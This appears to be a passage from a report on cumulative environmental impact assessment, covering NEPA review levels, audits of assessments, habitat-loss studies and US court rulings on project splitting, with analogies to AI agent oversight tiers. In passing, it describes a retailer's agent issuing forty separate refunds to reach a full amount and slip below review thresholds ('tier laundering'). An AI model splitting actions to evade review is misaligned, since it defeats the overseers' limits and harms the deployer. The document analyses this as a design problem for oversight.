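The next step is to estimate the combined effect and compare it with a limit. The expected flow is 660 litres a second, 40 less than the trout need. Yet the bottling company can argue that its plant makes no difference. If only the company builds, the flow is 740, which is enough for the trout. If everyone else builds and the company withdraws, the flow is 680, which is still too low. The estate and the two farms can each make the same argument, and all four would have their facts right. The assessors see the problem only if they start with what the trout need and count all the projects together.

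Some effects are harder to combine. Suppose a timber company also fells the trees that shade the river. The water gets warmer without shade, and it warms faster if withdrawals have made the river shallower, so the felling and the withdrawals may do more harm together than separate studies would suggest. Assessors look for such links with matrices that set actions against receptors and with diagrams that trace several actions to one receptor.

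Litres of water and felled trees cannot be added together, but a model can convert both into a change in water temperature. Choosing a receptor can therefore supply the common unit that most agent harms lack, if somebody knows how to make the conversion. Where there is too little data for a model, the International Association for Impact Assessment still considers it useful to establish whether conditions are getting better or worse.

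Once the assessors expect serious harm, they have to propose who should reduce it. The bottling company could fill tanks in winter and take no water in August, but that would raise the flow only to 680 litres a second. The other users would have to make up the remaining 20.

If the company has no tanks and all users share the full shortfall of 40 in proportion to what they take, everyone cuts back by about 12%. If only the four newcomers share it, each cuts back by 40%. Assessors can calculate both figures, but choosing between them is a political decision. The agency that issues the plant's permit may have no authority over the farms, which is why the International Association for Impact Assessment recommends joint measures when many parties contribute to the harm.

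Finally, somebody has to monitor the river, because the forecast may be wrong and a dry year could lower the natural flow. Under adaptive management, the responsible agency keeps measuring and changes the protective measures in response. For example, it might require the plant to stop pumping whenever the flow drops to 720.

NEPA only prescribes a procedure, so an agency that has properly considered the harm to the trout may still issue the permit unless another law forbids it. A deployer that copied only this part of environmental law would have well-informed reviewers but no limit on cumulative harm.

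### Three levels of review

Few actions get an analysis as thorough as the one for the river. Federal agencies ration review much as deployers do, and GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes three levels:

| Level | When an agency uses it | What the agency does | Estimated share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Categorical exclusion | The action is of a type that normally has no significant effect | Checks for unusual circumstances | About 95% |
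| Environmental assessment | The effects might be significant | Makes a shorter study, then either finds no significant impact or moves to a full statement | Under 5% |
| Environmental impact statement | The effects are likely to be significant | Studies the effects and the alternatives in detail | Under 1% |

Exclusions include putting up snow fences and building nesting platforms for wild birds. The shares are estimates by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, and they vary between agencies. Exclusions made up 95% of the Department of Energy's 9,060 reviews from 2008 to 2012, but 78% of the Forest Service's 14,574.

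Agencies exclude so much because fuller reviews are expensive and slow. Between 2003 and 2012, the Department of Energy paid its contractors a median of $1.4 million for an impact statement and $65,000 for an environmental assessment. Its officials said an exclusion usually took one or two days. Across the government, impact statements completed in 2012 took an average of 4.6 years.

A categorical exclusion is much like Bahidika's Tier 1. In both, somebody decides in advance that a type of action is normally harmless, and later actions of that type go ahead with little or no review. An impact statement is more like Tier 3, because a person examines the action before it happens. An environmental assessment has no real counterpart among the action tiers, because its main purpose is to find out how much review an action needs.

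Tier 1 is stricter than the American system in one respect, since it requires a log, without which the actions' effects can't be added up. Officials at the Department of Energy and the Forest Service told GAO that their systems left out some routine exclusions. The Department of Energy still counted about 8,600 exclusions in five years. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would pass that number in nine days.

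The records have improved since then. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) uses a collection of 120,000 documents from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the first to put all three levels of review into a standard form. But counting documents still doesn't measure the combined effects of the excluded actions.

The Council on Environmental Quality's old regulations guarded against this by allowing exclusions only for types of action that do not "individually or cumulatively" have a significant effect. An agency that wanted to exclude snow fences therefore had to consider the combined effect of all its snow fences. A deployer could apply the same test before it puts $50 refunds in Tier 1, by asking what a year of them could cost.

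### Assessing a region or a plan

In the river example, the bottling company's assessors had to find out what everyone else was doing. Assessors for the housing estate and the farms would have to repeat this work, perhaps with different boundaries and a different list of activities. Each applicant also has a reason to make its share of the impact look small.

A regional assessment avoids much of this by covering the whole area in one study. Hegmann and colleagues explain that such studies look at many future activities across a large region, often before any of them begins. For the river, assessors might conclude that all users together can take 300 litres a second in August. Existing users take 240, which leaves 60. The bottling plant would use 20 of those and the housing estate 35, leaving 5, which is too little for either farm.

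Each new applicant then only needs to compare its own withdrawal with what remains. The regional study has in effect turned the assessment into a running total with a ceiling, much like a privacy budget. The ceiling can still be wrong, for example if a drought cuts the natural flow to 900 and withdrawals of 300 leave the trout with too little water. Somebody also needs the authority to refuse the farms, and unless the rules divide the restriction among all of them, it falls entirely on whoever applies last.

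Strategic assessment starts at an earlier stage, with a policy, plan or programme, such as a government scheme to subsidise irrigation. American agencies do this in programmatic impact statements, and reviews of later projects can build on the results. The International Association for Impact Assessment argues that cumulative effects should be central to these studies.

A regional assessment of the thousand coding agents would have to start with the software project, since no single owner could carry it out. A strategic assessment of the retailer's agent would take place before the agent had issued any refunds, and would examine the rule that lets it refund up to $50 without review.

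Hegmann and colleagues note that most Canadian projects never went beyond a simple screening, although most advice on cumulative effects was written for large projects. Their own guide also concentrates on large projects, but it includes a section on small ones.

### The law since 2025

The American regulations are no longer in force. They rested on a 1977 order by President Carter, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality concluded that it had no authority to keep binding rules without the order. It withdrew them effective April 2025 and confirmed the decision in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), after receiving more than 100,000 comments. The rules on cumulative effects had already changed twice. A 2020 rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), repealed the 1978 definition, and a 2022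 rule brought cumulative effects back.

NEPA remains in force, and agencies must still study the reasonably foreseeable effects of their actions. But the act doesn't mention cumulative effects, and agencies' new procedures generally don't either. The law firm Van Ness Feldman lists among the main changes that cumulative impacts are no longer a distinct category. Under the council's guidance of September 2025, summarised in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*, agencies need not analyse the effects of other projects separate in time or place. The wording follows the Supreme Court's *Seven County* ruling of May 2025.

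The Department of the Interior, in its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), calls the division into direct, indirect and cumulative effects artificial. It maintains that it has not changed which effects its bureaus must consider by law, but its handbook makes it optional to analyse other projects. A bureau reviewing the bottling plant could apparently stop its analysis at a flow of 740, which is enough for the trout, and leave out the estate and both farms.

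Courts have not settled how much agencies can leave out of their reviews. According to WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), agencies can still lose cases if they ignore obviously adjacent projects, but most of those cases concern reviews done under the old procedures.

The Department of the Interior also changed its rules on exclusions in two ways that matter for action tiers. It removed the word "cumulative" from one of the checks for unusual circumstances, and it lets a bureau approve a large action made up of smaller ones by applying a separate exclusion to each part. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, objected to a similar rule at the Army Corps of Engineers because it exempts actions that no single exclusion covers.

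That comes close to tier laundering, except that the bureau sees the whole action. The Department of the Interior requires the bureau to check the complete proposal for unusual circumstances, which nobody did for the forty refunds. How well this safeguard works depends largely on how thorough the check is.

Other laws still require cumulative assessment. California's environmental law does, and the *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* from Caltrans, the state's transport department, remains online for reviews under it. The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment requires developers to describe how a project's effects combine with those of other existing or approved projects. The EU's Habitats Directive also requires an assessment of any plan or project likely to harm a protected site significantly, alone or in combination with others. Canada's Impact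 Assessment Act of 2019 requires assessments of major projects to consider cumulative effects with other past and future activities, and also provides for regional and strategic assessments.

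## Audits of cumulative assessments and the reasons they fall short

American agencies often left cumulative effects out of their reviews even when federal rules required agencies to include them. McCold and Holman (1995), in *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments*, checked 89 environmental assessments, the middle level of federal review, and found that only 35 (39%) mentioned cumulative impacts.

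Most of those 35 had faults too, and some had more than one. In eight, the assessors said there were no cumulative impacts but gave no evidence. In five, they accepted that there might be some but dismissed them as insignificant, again without evidence. In 19, they covered only some resources. In 18, they listed only other projects of a similar type, usually the agency's own. An agency reviewing a new road this way might count its other roads but not the houses and quarries beside them.

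*Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments* (Burris, Knox and colleagues, 1997) reports a similar result from 30 assessments of various kinds of project. Only 14 used the term "cumulative impacts". In those, the assessors usually described the impacts in words without stating the area and period they had considered or the method they had used, so nobody could check their conclusions.

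Both samples are small and about thirty years old. Full impact statements may have addressed cumulative impacts better. Cooper and Canter (1997), in *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements*, reviewed 33 of them and found that their treatment of cumulative impacts had improved since 1990 but was still inconsistent. But full statements are rare, so this improvement leaves out nearly all small actions.

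These reviews show that agencies often lacked the evidence for their conclusions. This matters because a finding of no significant impact ends the process, so if nobody has assessed the total by then, probably nobody will. An assessment that omits cumulative effects has not necessarily missed any harm, since some projects have no such effects worth discussing. Nor does an excellent study guarantee that the agency will prevent harm, since it can still let the river it studied run dry.

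### What specialists say about the practice

In the harshest verdict, *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (Duinker and Greig, 2006) concludes that the usual kind of cumulative assessment does more damage than good. Duinker and Greig are Canadians with some twenty years in the field. Canadian law has required cumulative assessment since 1995, so people may assume that somebody is looking after the fish or the forest as a whole, even if nobody is.

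Duinker and Greig acknowledge that they are drawing on their careers rather than a formal review. They give few examples and do not show that the public is reassured. Their account of the incentives is more convincing. An applicant wants approval at the lowest cost and has little reason to investigate other people's projects, so the cumulative assessment becomes a token chapter at the end of the study.

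*Looking Up, Down, and Sideways* (Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker, 2017) describes the typical cumulative effects chapter as short, separate and certain to conclude that any such effects are insignificant. It gives a quarry in Nova Scotia and a mining project in Ontario as examples. Duinker co-wrote both this paper and the one with Greig, so the two are not independent evidence. But Sinclair and colleagues also cite Canter and Ross's 2010 review, among other works, for their view that practice is weak and progress slow. Duinker and Greig summarise an earlier review of 12 Canadian assessments, which found poorly chosen scope, weak analysis and weak follow-up.

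Better laws have not been enough to change this. In *Cumulative effects assessment requirements in selected developed and developing countries*, Olagunju, Appiah and colleagues compare Australia, Brazil, Canada, Ghana, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria and the United Kingdom. All eight have either a legal requirement or some record of practice. Canada has required cumulative assessments for decades, but the chapter rates its practice as deficient at best and absent at worst.

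The published record may make cumulative assessment look somewhat worse than it is. Blakley and Russell (2019), in *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*, reviewed 171 academic papers from 2008 to 2018 and found that the concept was still poorly understood. They also point out that practical advances often appear only in government and technical reports, which a search of academic journals would miss.

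### Measured losses

Somebody has to measure the river or the forest to learn what happened to it. In *Lots of loss with little scrutiny*, Ward and colleagues (2019) measured habitat loss in Australia by combining satellite data on forest and woodland with the ranges of 1,638 threatened species, migratory species and ecological communities. Between 2000 and 2017, people cleared more than 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat. Over 93% of it, about 7.2 million hectares, was never referred to the federal government for assessment.

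An article about the study, SBS's *Environment laws have failed to tackle the extinction emergency. Here's the proof*, suggests some reasons: a referral cost larger companies A$6,577, and some landholders may not have known about the law or may have ignored it.

The figures don't show how large the separate clearings were. If many were big enough to need a referral, then much of the loss came from a failure to enforce the referral rule, and adding up small clearings would not have prevented it. The study mapped potential habitat, so the species may not have lived on every hectare. Even with these caveats, the review process could not limit the total loss, because more than nine-tenths of it was never referred.

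Even referred projects could go without closer study. Biodiversity Council's *New study finds EPBC Act assessment decisions are having little effect* (2024) reports on research led by Natalya Maitz into referred projects in Queensland and New South Wales. The government had judged some of them unlikely to have a significant impact and let them go ahead without further assessment or any duty to reduce the damage. Those projects cleared 8,176 hectares of threatened species' habitat, about half of the loss the researchers found. They accounted for 82% of the habitat loss for the spotted-tail quoll, a marsupial predator.

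The projects classed as "minor" did about as much damage as those classed as "major". Maitz blames poor decisions about particular projects, and some of those projects may well have been significant on their own. The remedy for those would be to classify them more accurately rather than to keep a running total of damage.

A study of wetlands around Portland, Oregon, comes closer to isolating the effect of small decisions. According to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Cumulative Impacts to Wetlands and the Need for a New Approach* (2005), 40% of the wetlands inventoried in 1981–82 were gone by 1992. The researchers attributed most of the loss to urban growth. They concluded that small, often isolated wetlands had disappeared because officials decided permits one project at a time without considering the overall pattern. After also reviewing the wider literature, the department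 calls this permit-by-permit approach the best-documented cause of cumulative damage to wetlands.

In California, permit records were too incomplete to calculate the total change in wetland area. *Impacts of section 404 permits requiring compensatory mitigation on wetlands in California* covers 324 federal permits from 1971 to 1987 that let developers damage wetlands on condition that they provided others in compensation. The permits recorded damage to 1,176 hectares and required 1,256 hectares in return, an apparent gain of 80. But 38% of the damaged wetlands and 42% of the replacements had no usable figure for area, so the true balance could easily have been a loss. The 1,256 hectares also include all the wetland that the permits required, whether or not developers provided it.

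Officials seldom limited the damage by refusing permits. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, found in federal data that officials denied 215 of 3,762 Californian applications from 1988 to 1994, and 112 of those denials were for one water project. Officials can also attach conditions to a permit, so the low number of denials doesn't prove that they were careless.

A later survey by SCCWRP, a research agency for Southern California's coastal waters, found that only 25% of the length of the region's wadeable streams was in good biological condition between 2009 and 2013. The figure was 60% in open country, 9% in farmland and 2% in towns. Either many small changes to the land or a few large ones would produce this pattern, and the survey did not link the streams' condition to permits.

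None of these measurements has a proper comparison group, such as similar valleys where agencies assessed cumulative effects well. They show that losses continued while a system of review was in place. It is harder to tell how much of the loss better assessments would have prevented, and the best evidence on that comes from how particular assessments went wrong.

### How a real loss comes to look trivial

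An assessment can miss cumulative harm by comparing a single project with something enormous. In the Australian study, koalas lost about a million hectares of potential habitat, or 2.3%, which implies an original total of about 43 million. A farmer who cleared 100 hectares could truthfully report a loss of about 0.0002%. Ten thousand such farmers would account for the whole million hectares, yet reviewers would have had little reason to stop any of them. A $50 refund also looks tiny compared with a retailer's annual sales.

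Some assessors go further and reason that a project with no significant effect of its own can't contribute to a cumulative one. Wildesen (2009), in *A Profound Misunderstanding*, lists this among the common errors she encountered as a consultant and trainer. Duinker and Greig counter this reasoning with an example much like the trout river, in which two withdrawals are each harmless alone but together devastate the fish.

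Losses also look smaller when assessors measure them against a recent baseline. In King County, Washington, a group of mossy peatlands covered 406 acres in 1958, and a study published in 2002 found 125 acres left. Suppose a developer now wants to fill five of those acres. The project would destroy 4% of the remaining peatland, but assessors would need the 1958 figure to see that it would bring the total loss to 70%.

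Duinker and Greig argue that assessors should compare possible futures, because nobody can undo what earlier projects did. This conflicts less than it seems to with the International Association for Impact Assessment's advice to describe past conditions. Duinker and Greig want to keep the total stress within what the receptor can bear, and that limit doesn't change when conditions do. If trout need 700 litres a second, they need it whatever the flow was last year. A record of past conditions matters most where nobody knows the limit, which is usually the case.

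The size of the study area can matter even more than the baseline. In 2007 the Saskatchewan highways ministry got approval to widen about 110 kilometres of road without an environmental assessment, on the view that proper precautions would make significant effects unlikely. A later study, reported in Noble's *Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (2010), found that the 31-metre-wide construction strip contained all or part of more than 120 wetlands, with an area of 50 hectares. Within 500 metres of the road, the researchers found 458 wetlands covering 1,115 hectares, which they considered at risk from the road and from the farm drainage that tends to follow new ditches.

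The wider boundary takes in 22 times as much wetland. Not all of it will be harmed, but an applicant who is allowed to choose the boundary has a reason to prefer the strip. Honest assessors can also disagree. *Questionnaire checklist for cumulative impacts* (Canter and Kamath, 1995) attributes the neglect of cumulative impacts partly to confusion over boundaries in space and time. Wildesen recalls that two offices of one federal agency studied the same kinds of action in the Powder River Basin of Montana and Wyoming and reached widely different results.

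It is just as easy to choose too short a time period. Duinker and Greig criticize assessors who look only a few years ahead. Olagunju and colleagues find that Australian studies of coal seam gas are particularly poor at stating what period they cover, even though the effects are likely to last a long time.

### Missing data and missing limits

An applicant who does want to count everyone's projects may be unable to. Companies often keep their plans secret, and Duinker and Greig give the Cheviot Mine in Alberta as a case where the assessors couldn't obtain other developers' plans. They were unwilling to invent the details, so a serious cumulative analysis seemed impossible. (The same assessment has admirers. Sinclair and colleagues note that other specialists credit it with some elements of good practice.)

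Duinker and Greig would require applicants to share their plans and assessors to work through several scenarios for developments those plans don't cover. Sinclair and colleagues think the law should require government agencies to supply the missing information, because an applicant is badly placed to find out what everyone else intends. The owners of coding agents have much the same difficulty as the mine's assessors in finding out what others plan to do.

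Even with complete data, assessors would need a limit to compare the total with. The United States has agreed standards for air, water and toxic chemicals, but Wildesen found none for many other things people value, such as scenery or the health of rangeland. In the oil and gas fields of the American West, assessors often measured effects in acres of disturbed land, the only unit available at that scale. The agency accepted the cumulative effects as long as the total disturbed area stayed below the figure in its own plan.

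That is a running total with a ceiling, but the ceiling is not based on what the wildlife can tolerate. Acreage is also a poor measure of the harm, since a hundred one-acre drilling pads scattered over a valley can break up far more habitat than a single hundred-acre site. A deployer would have the same kind of limit if it capped its agent at 1,000 emails a day because the agent had never sent more than 900.

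Asking people what they will accept doesn't solve the problem, at least for ecological limits. Duinker and Greig quote the researcher Robert Ziemer, who observed that the "threshold" is often just the point when the public becomes alarmed enough to demand action. By then a fish population may already have collapsed.

### Small projects without an overseer

Cumulative harm comes largely from small projects, which get the least review. One area of native prairie and sand dunes in south-west Saskatchewan, covering about 1,940 square kilometres, has about 1,500 gas wells and more than 3,000 kilometres of roads and trails. Noble reports that only five of the well proposals went through a full environmental assessment. All five assessments concluded that the impacts were not significant, and none discussed cumulative effects.

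These were provincial decisions, but the federal system was similar. About 99% of Canadian federal assessments were screenings, the most basic kind, which the government designed for routine projects. In New Zealand, the legal definition of an "effect" includes cumulative effects, but most applications are for small local activities that receive brief assessments. Olagunju and colleagues write that nobody would expect these assessments to deal with cumulative effects at all.

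In the American system, Wildesen found little guidance on cumulative effects for the two lower levels of review, exclusions and environmental assessments. An official at those levels finds "no significant impact" for each new fence but has no method for telling when the fences together have become significant. Many of the people doing this work also had no training in it. In one document Wildesen cites, an agency acknowledged the public's wish for access to its land and then stated, without connecting the two points, that cumulative effects were not significant.

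Checking the class of actions as a whole from time to time takes less work than reviewing every fence properly. Bahidika's Tier 1 provides for something like this with its logs and periodic audits, but an auditor who judges each log entry on its own will repeat the officials' mistake.

Responsibility for the total may also be divided. In Washington State, cities and counties make most decisions about land use. State and federal agencies regulate some of what happens in wetlands, but not the use of the higher ground around them, which affects how much water the wetlands receive. Neighbouring local governments may each enforce their own rules faithfully and still protect the same wetland differently. The Washington State Department of Ecology describes how one might require a 200-foot protective strip along a wetland while its neighbour requires 50 feet along the same stretch.

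The department had little direct evidence of how much damage such mismatches do, and it offers them as a hypothesis. The gap in authority is clearer, and the department illustrates it with a comparison from Gosselink and Lee, who imagined a damaged mosaic of a mother and child. If restorers judge each tile separately and keep the finest, they may lose the picture.

Having a single national regulator doesn't solve the problem either. Olagunju and colleagues observe that Canada assesses major oil pipelines one at a time, which rules out assessing their combined effects.

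Last, agencies and developers often fail to check what happened after approval. Follow-up was one of the weaknesses found in the review of 12 Canadian assessments. The Saskatchewan highway permit's only requirement for managing the road's impacts was that the builders follow guidelines for protecting wetlands. In California, regulators required wetlands to be replaced under all 324 permits, but for many permits they couldn't have told from the records how large the replacement was supposed to be.

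Without follow-up, the other faults persist. An assessor who wrongly forecast an insignificant effect never learns of the error, and the next assessor uses the same method. Public confidence may make this worse. The Washington State Department of Ecology cites a concern that case-by-case decisions create an illusion of protection, which removes the pressure to change the rules. Duinker and Greig make a similar argument about false reassurance. Both are worries more than measured effects.

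### Whether regional studies and better data solve the problem

Most of the critics want governments to carry out regional assessments. These would address several of the faults at once, because the applicant would no longer choose the boundaries, guess at its neighbours' plans or decide what counts as trivial.

Two attempts in Colorado, both involving Wildesen, show how hard the study itself can be. The first was meant to give four highway projects in El Paso County a shared account of the region's past, present and expected development. Two panels of experts met for about a year. Much of the data they needed didn't exist, and the rest came in incompatible formats, covered the wrong years or was too fragmentary to trust. They produced a narrative history of the region, which was of little use for judging a particular road.

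For the second attempt, the sponsors chose the Denver area, where data were more plentiful, and gave the job to a university to avoid the time and cost limits of private consultants. The researchers spent more than four years on it, gathered data from 60 sources and examined over 100 measures. Even so, gaps in the data remained, the participants couldn't agree on limits for acceptable harm, and highway engineers found the method hard to apply.

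A good regional plan can also fail because nobody carries it out. Specialists developed a framework linking regional, local and project studies for the Oak Ridges Moraine, an ecologically sensitive area in southern Ontario, but according to Duinker and Greig, nobody ever used it to manage cumulative effects. A similar failure is possible under Canada's 2019 law, which lets the environment minister order a regional assessment but doesn't require one. Olagunju and colleagues point out that the law also gives no guidance on how later project reviews should use the results.

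The best counter-example is Queensland's groundwater scheme. Coal seam gas companies pump out water to release the gas, and neighbouring gas fields can draw on the same groundwater. The state designates "cumulative management areas" and has a clear procedure for regularly predicting and reporting the impacts across each one. Industry pays most of the cost. Olagunju and colleagues consider the scheme unusually detailed by Australian standards and expect its clarity to help in practice.

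The Queensland scheme is a partial success. Someone there has a legal duty to total the impacts and does so repeatedly, which neither Colorado study achieved. But the scheme gives only fairly weak protection to ecosystems that depend on groundwater, and the chapter describes how the arrangements work without measuring whether the groundwater has benefited. Australian assessments of this kind also still lack baseline data, and it is still unclear which company should deal with a shared impact.

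The difference probably comes largely from how much each tried to cover. Queensland's scheme deals with one resource and mainly one industry, which can be made to pay. The Colorado researchers covered many resources, several of them hard to measure and most without an agreed limit. Olagunju and colleagues warn that Queensland's arrangements would need careful changes before anyone used them for something other than groundwater. By the same reasoning, the retailer should be able to total its agent's refunds fairly easily, because they are all in dollars and all its own. Measuring the total effect of many companies' agents on the public's time or trust would be much more like the Denver study.

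## American court cases on projects split into parts

When an American agency reviews a road or a pipeline one piece at a time, it can find every piece harmless and never assess the whole. Opponents have taken agencies to court over such reviews since the early 1970s. NEPA gives little detail about what a review must cover, so judges and the Council on Environmental Quality had to work out when several pieces count as one project. A retailer that wants to add up its agent's refunds needs a similar rule to decide which refunds to count together.

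### Both ends of an expressway

Texas planned an expressway of six to eight lanes through the Brackenridge-Olmos Parklands in San Antonio. Because federal money would help pay for it, the US transportation secretary could approve a route through parkland only if there was no feasible and prudent alternative. In 1970 the secretary, John Volpe, authorised work on the two ends of the road and postponed the section through the parks. Once the ends were in place, planners would have little choice but to join them through the parks.

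According to The Texas Observer (1971), construction began on 20 November. Four days later the San Antonio Conservation Society, which had sued, announced that it was giving up because it was losing. About 200 members disagreed and carried on as individuals, so the case is titled *Named Individual Members of the San Antonio Conservation Society v. Texas Highway Department*. The Supreme Court halted construction on 7 December and lifted the halt two weeks later, with three justices dissenting (Environmental Law Reporter, 1970).

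In August 1971, a federal appeals court ruled for the members (Fifth Circuit, 1971). It held that the secretary could not approve a highway in segments if doing so would leave planners with no alternative to taking parkland (Environmental Law Reporter, 1971). This problem with splitting a project is separate from the accumulation of small harms. Even if the two ends did no damage to the parks, building them would have settled the route through the middle before the secretary had decided on it.

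The victory didn't last. In 1973 Congress ended the federal role in the section through the parks. The following year, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), the court held that this section was useful enough on its own to count as a state road, which made it exempt from federal environmental law.

### Connected and cumulative actions

In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Sierra Club wanted a single environmental impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains, which cover parts of Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas. The Department of the Interior had studied its national coal-leasing programme and was reviewing mines one by one. The Supreme Court ruled against the Sierra Club because nobody had proposed a plan for the region, so a regional statement would have had nothing to assess.

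But the justices added that an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and will have a cumulative effect on one region. Later courts relied heavily on that passage. It does not cover projects that nobody has proposed yet or that are before a different agency, so an applicant who files one proposal at a time leaves the agency fewer proposals to consider together.

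The 1978 regulations named three kinds of action that agencies should study together. Actions are connected if one triggers another, if one cannot go ahead without another, or if they are interdependent parts of a larger action that justifies them. Cumulative actions are proposals that together have significant effects. Similar actions share a feature, such as timing or location, that makes it sensible to study them together.

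Connected actions differ from cumulative ones mainly in that they are linked by their purpose rather than their effects. A deployer that looked only for connected actions would catch the forty refunds for the office chairs, because the agent issued each one only to reach the full amount, but would miss the twenty unrelated wrong refunds a day.

*Thomas v. Peterson* (Hapke, 1985) discusses the first appeals ruling to interpret these regulations. The Forest Service wanted to build a road into the Jersey Jack area of the Nez Perce National Forest in Idaho so it could sell timber there. It assessed the road alone and found no significant impact. It then assessed two timber sales separately, according to a summary by AASHTO, the association of state highway officials. None of the three studies covered the combined effects of the road and the sales.

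In *Thomas v. Peterson*, the Ninth Circuit required a single environmental impact statement for a road and the timber sales it would serve, because the sales couldn't go ahead without the road and the Forest Service wouldn't have built the road without the sales. The Forest Service argued that the sales were still too uncertain to assess. The court replied that if they were certain enough to justify the road, they were certain enough for a study of their effects. I find this the most useful reasoning in these cases, because it stops an agency from counting on future timber sales to justify the cost of a road and then calling the same sales speculative when it assesses the damage.

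### Four upgrades to one pipeline

The facts in the D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014) come closest to the forty refunds. Tennessee Gas, a pipeline company, was upgrading almost 200 miles of a line that carries gas from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. It laid a 30-inch pipe alongside the old 24-inch one and connected the two. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such pipelines, received four applications and reviewed each one separately:

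| Project | New pipe | Status during FERC's review of the Northeast Project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 Line Project | About 130 miles | Under construction until November 2011 |
| Northeast Supply Diversification Project | 6.8 miles | Application pending |
| Northeast Project | 40 miles | Application filed March 2011, approved May 2012 |
| MPP Project | 7.9 miles | Application filed December 2011 |

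Environmental groups challenged FERC's review of the Northeast Project, which had found no significant impact. By the groups' figures, that project cleared 265 acres of forest, and the four projects together permanently deforested 628 acres. FERC dismissed the other projects as "not expected to significantly contribute to cumulative impacts". It excluded one of them partly because it was at least 25 miles from the Northeast Project, although the same gas would flow through both.

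The judges applied two tests from earlier cases. The first was whether the project had logical end points. FERC argued that one end point was no more logical than another. The judges replied that this reasoning would have let FERC approve the pipeline a foot at a time.

The court also asked whether the project had substantial independent utility, meaning roughly that it would be worth building without the others. FERC pointed out that gas shippers had signed separate contracts for the capacity each project added. But the company had to sign up customers before FERC would approve any expansion, so it could have had a separate contract for each part however it divided the work. No customer took gas from the Northeast Project alone. All the gas entered at one end of the line and passed through all four projects on its way to the other.

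The projects also depended on each other financially. The first added capacity for 350,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is about 1,000 cubic feet of gas) with 130 miles of pipe. The Northeast Project added 636,000 with only 40 miles, nearly six times as much capacity per mile. Tennessee Gas had told FERC that the earlier, more expensive work made this cheap expansion possible.

The company also said that it had not planned the whole upgrade when it began the first project. The judges accepted that this might be true, but they looked at what FERC knew when it reviewed the Northeast Project. By then, the first project was under way and commenters had pointed out how all the projects fitted together. Splitting, like tier laundering, therefore didn't depend on a plan to evade review.

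The judges wrote that they would have been more inclined to treat the two projects as independent if the first had been in service for ten years before the Northeast application. In effect, they were choosing a time window for considering projects together, though they did not specify its length.

All three judges found FERC's treatment of cumulative effects inadequate, but Judge Brown would not have ruled on splitting. Judge Silberman joined the ruling on splitting because of its emphasis on timing, but thought cumulative effects were the stronger ground. The court sent both issues back to FERC in June 2014, when Tennessee Gas had already built most or all of the pipeline.

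### Where courts have allowed a split

In 1987 the same court upheld a split in *Coalition on Sensible Transportation v. Dole*. The government planned to widen about sixteen miles of Interstate 270, north-west of Washington, and to modify five interchanges. The widening would stop at a spur just short of where the road joins the Beltway, the city's ring road. The judges found the Beltway no more logical as an end point, since 45% of the traffic neither began nor ended its journey there.

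Widening one road in a network nearly always helps traffic on others. If that benefit made the roads a single project, the judges reasoned, no road could have independent utility. Drivers could use the sixteen wider miles even if nobody widened the next road, whereas the value of the Northeast Project depended on the pipe on either side of it.

Another 1987 case, *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley*, concerned a subway whose planners had abandoned a long line in favour of a shorter one. The court let the agency assess the short line alone. It considered whether the short line had logical end points and independent utility, and whether building it would rule out alternatives or commit federal money to related projects. By contrast, building the two ends of the San Antonio expressway would have ruled out alternatives.

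These tests are much better for identifying extreme cases than for drawing an exact line. FERC and the judges looked at the same contracts, but FERC saw four independent projects and the judges saw one, so it matters a great deal who has the final say.

### The Utah railway

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court gave agencies much more say over which environmental effects to study. A railway company and a group of Utah counties wanted to build 88 miles of track from the oil-producing Uinta Basin to the national rail network, which would let the basin's waxy crude oil reach refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, acknowledged that more drilling and refining might follow but did not analyse their effects in detail.

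*The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains why the D.C. Circuit threw out the Board's approval of the railway. The Board could refuse a railway whose environmental harm outweighed its benefits, and this railway's undisputed purpose was to expand oil production. The D.C. Circuit therefore concluded that the Board had the power to prevent the harm from the oil and had to study that harm.

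The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 on 29 May 2025 (SCOTUSblog). It held that courts owe agencies substantial deference about what to study and in how much detail, as long as their choices are reasonable and reasonably explained. It also held that the Board did not have to study the effects of projects "separate in time or place" from the railway, even foreseeable ones. This applied especially to the oil wells and refineries, because the Board had no authority over them.

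A review may have to cover effects that occur far away. If the railway itself polluted a river, for example, the Board might still have to consider fish many miles downstream. The ruling excuses agencies from studying harm that results from someone else's separate project, though they may study more than the law requires.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by two other justices, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. She reasoned that the Board could not lawfully reject the railway on the basis of the products it would carry, so information about the harm from the oil could not affect its decision.

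### What remains of the rule against splitting

The Supreme Court did not abolish the rule. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) cites a passage where the justices accept that projects may be so closely related in time and place that they form a single project within one agency's authority. Their example was a housing development built at the same time as the ski resort next to it. The Tennessee Gas upgrades fit this description well, since they were adjacent, overlapped in time and all needed FERC's approval. So do the Idaho road and its timber sales, which the Forest Service controlled.

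But such cases have become harder to win. According to Kranz and Perls, judges now decide for themselves whether an agency has authority over another project, which is a question of law. Judges defer to the agency on how far a project extends and whether another is separate from it, which are questions of fact. An agency accused of splitting a project therefore has considerable freedom to decide whether it was a single project. Kranz and Perls warn that the ruling could blur the line between separate projects and unlawful splitting.

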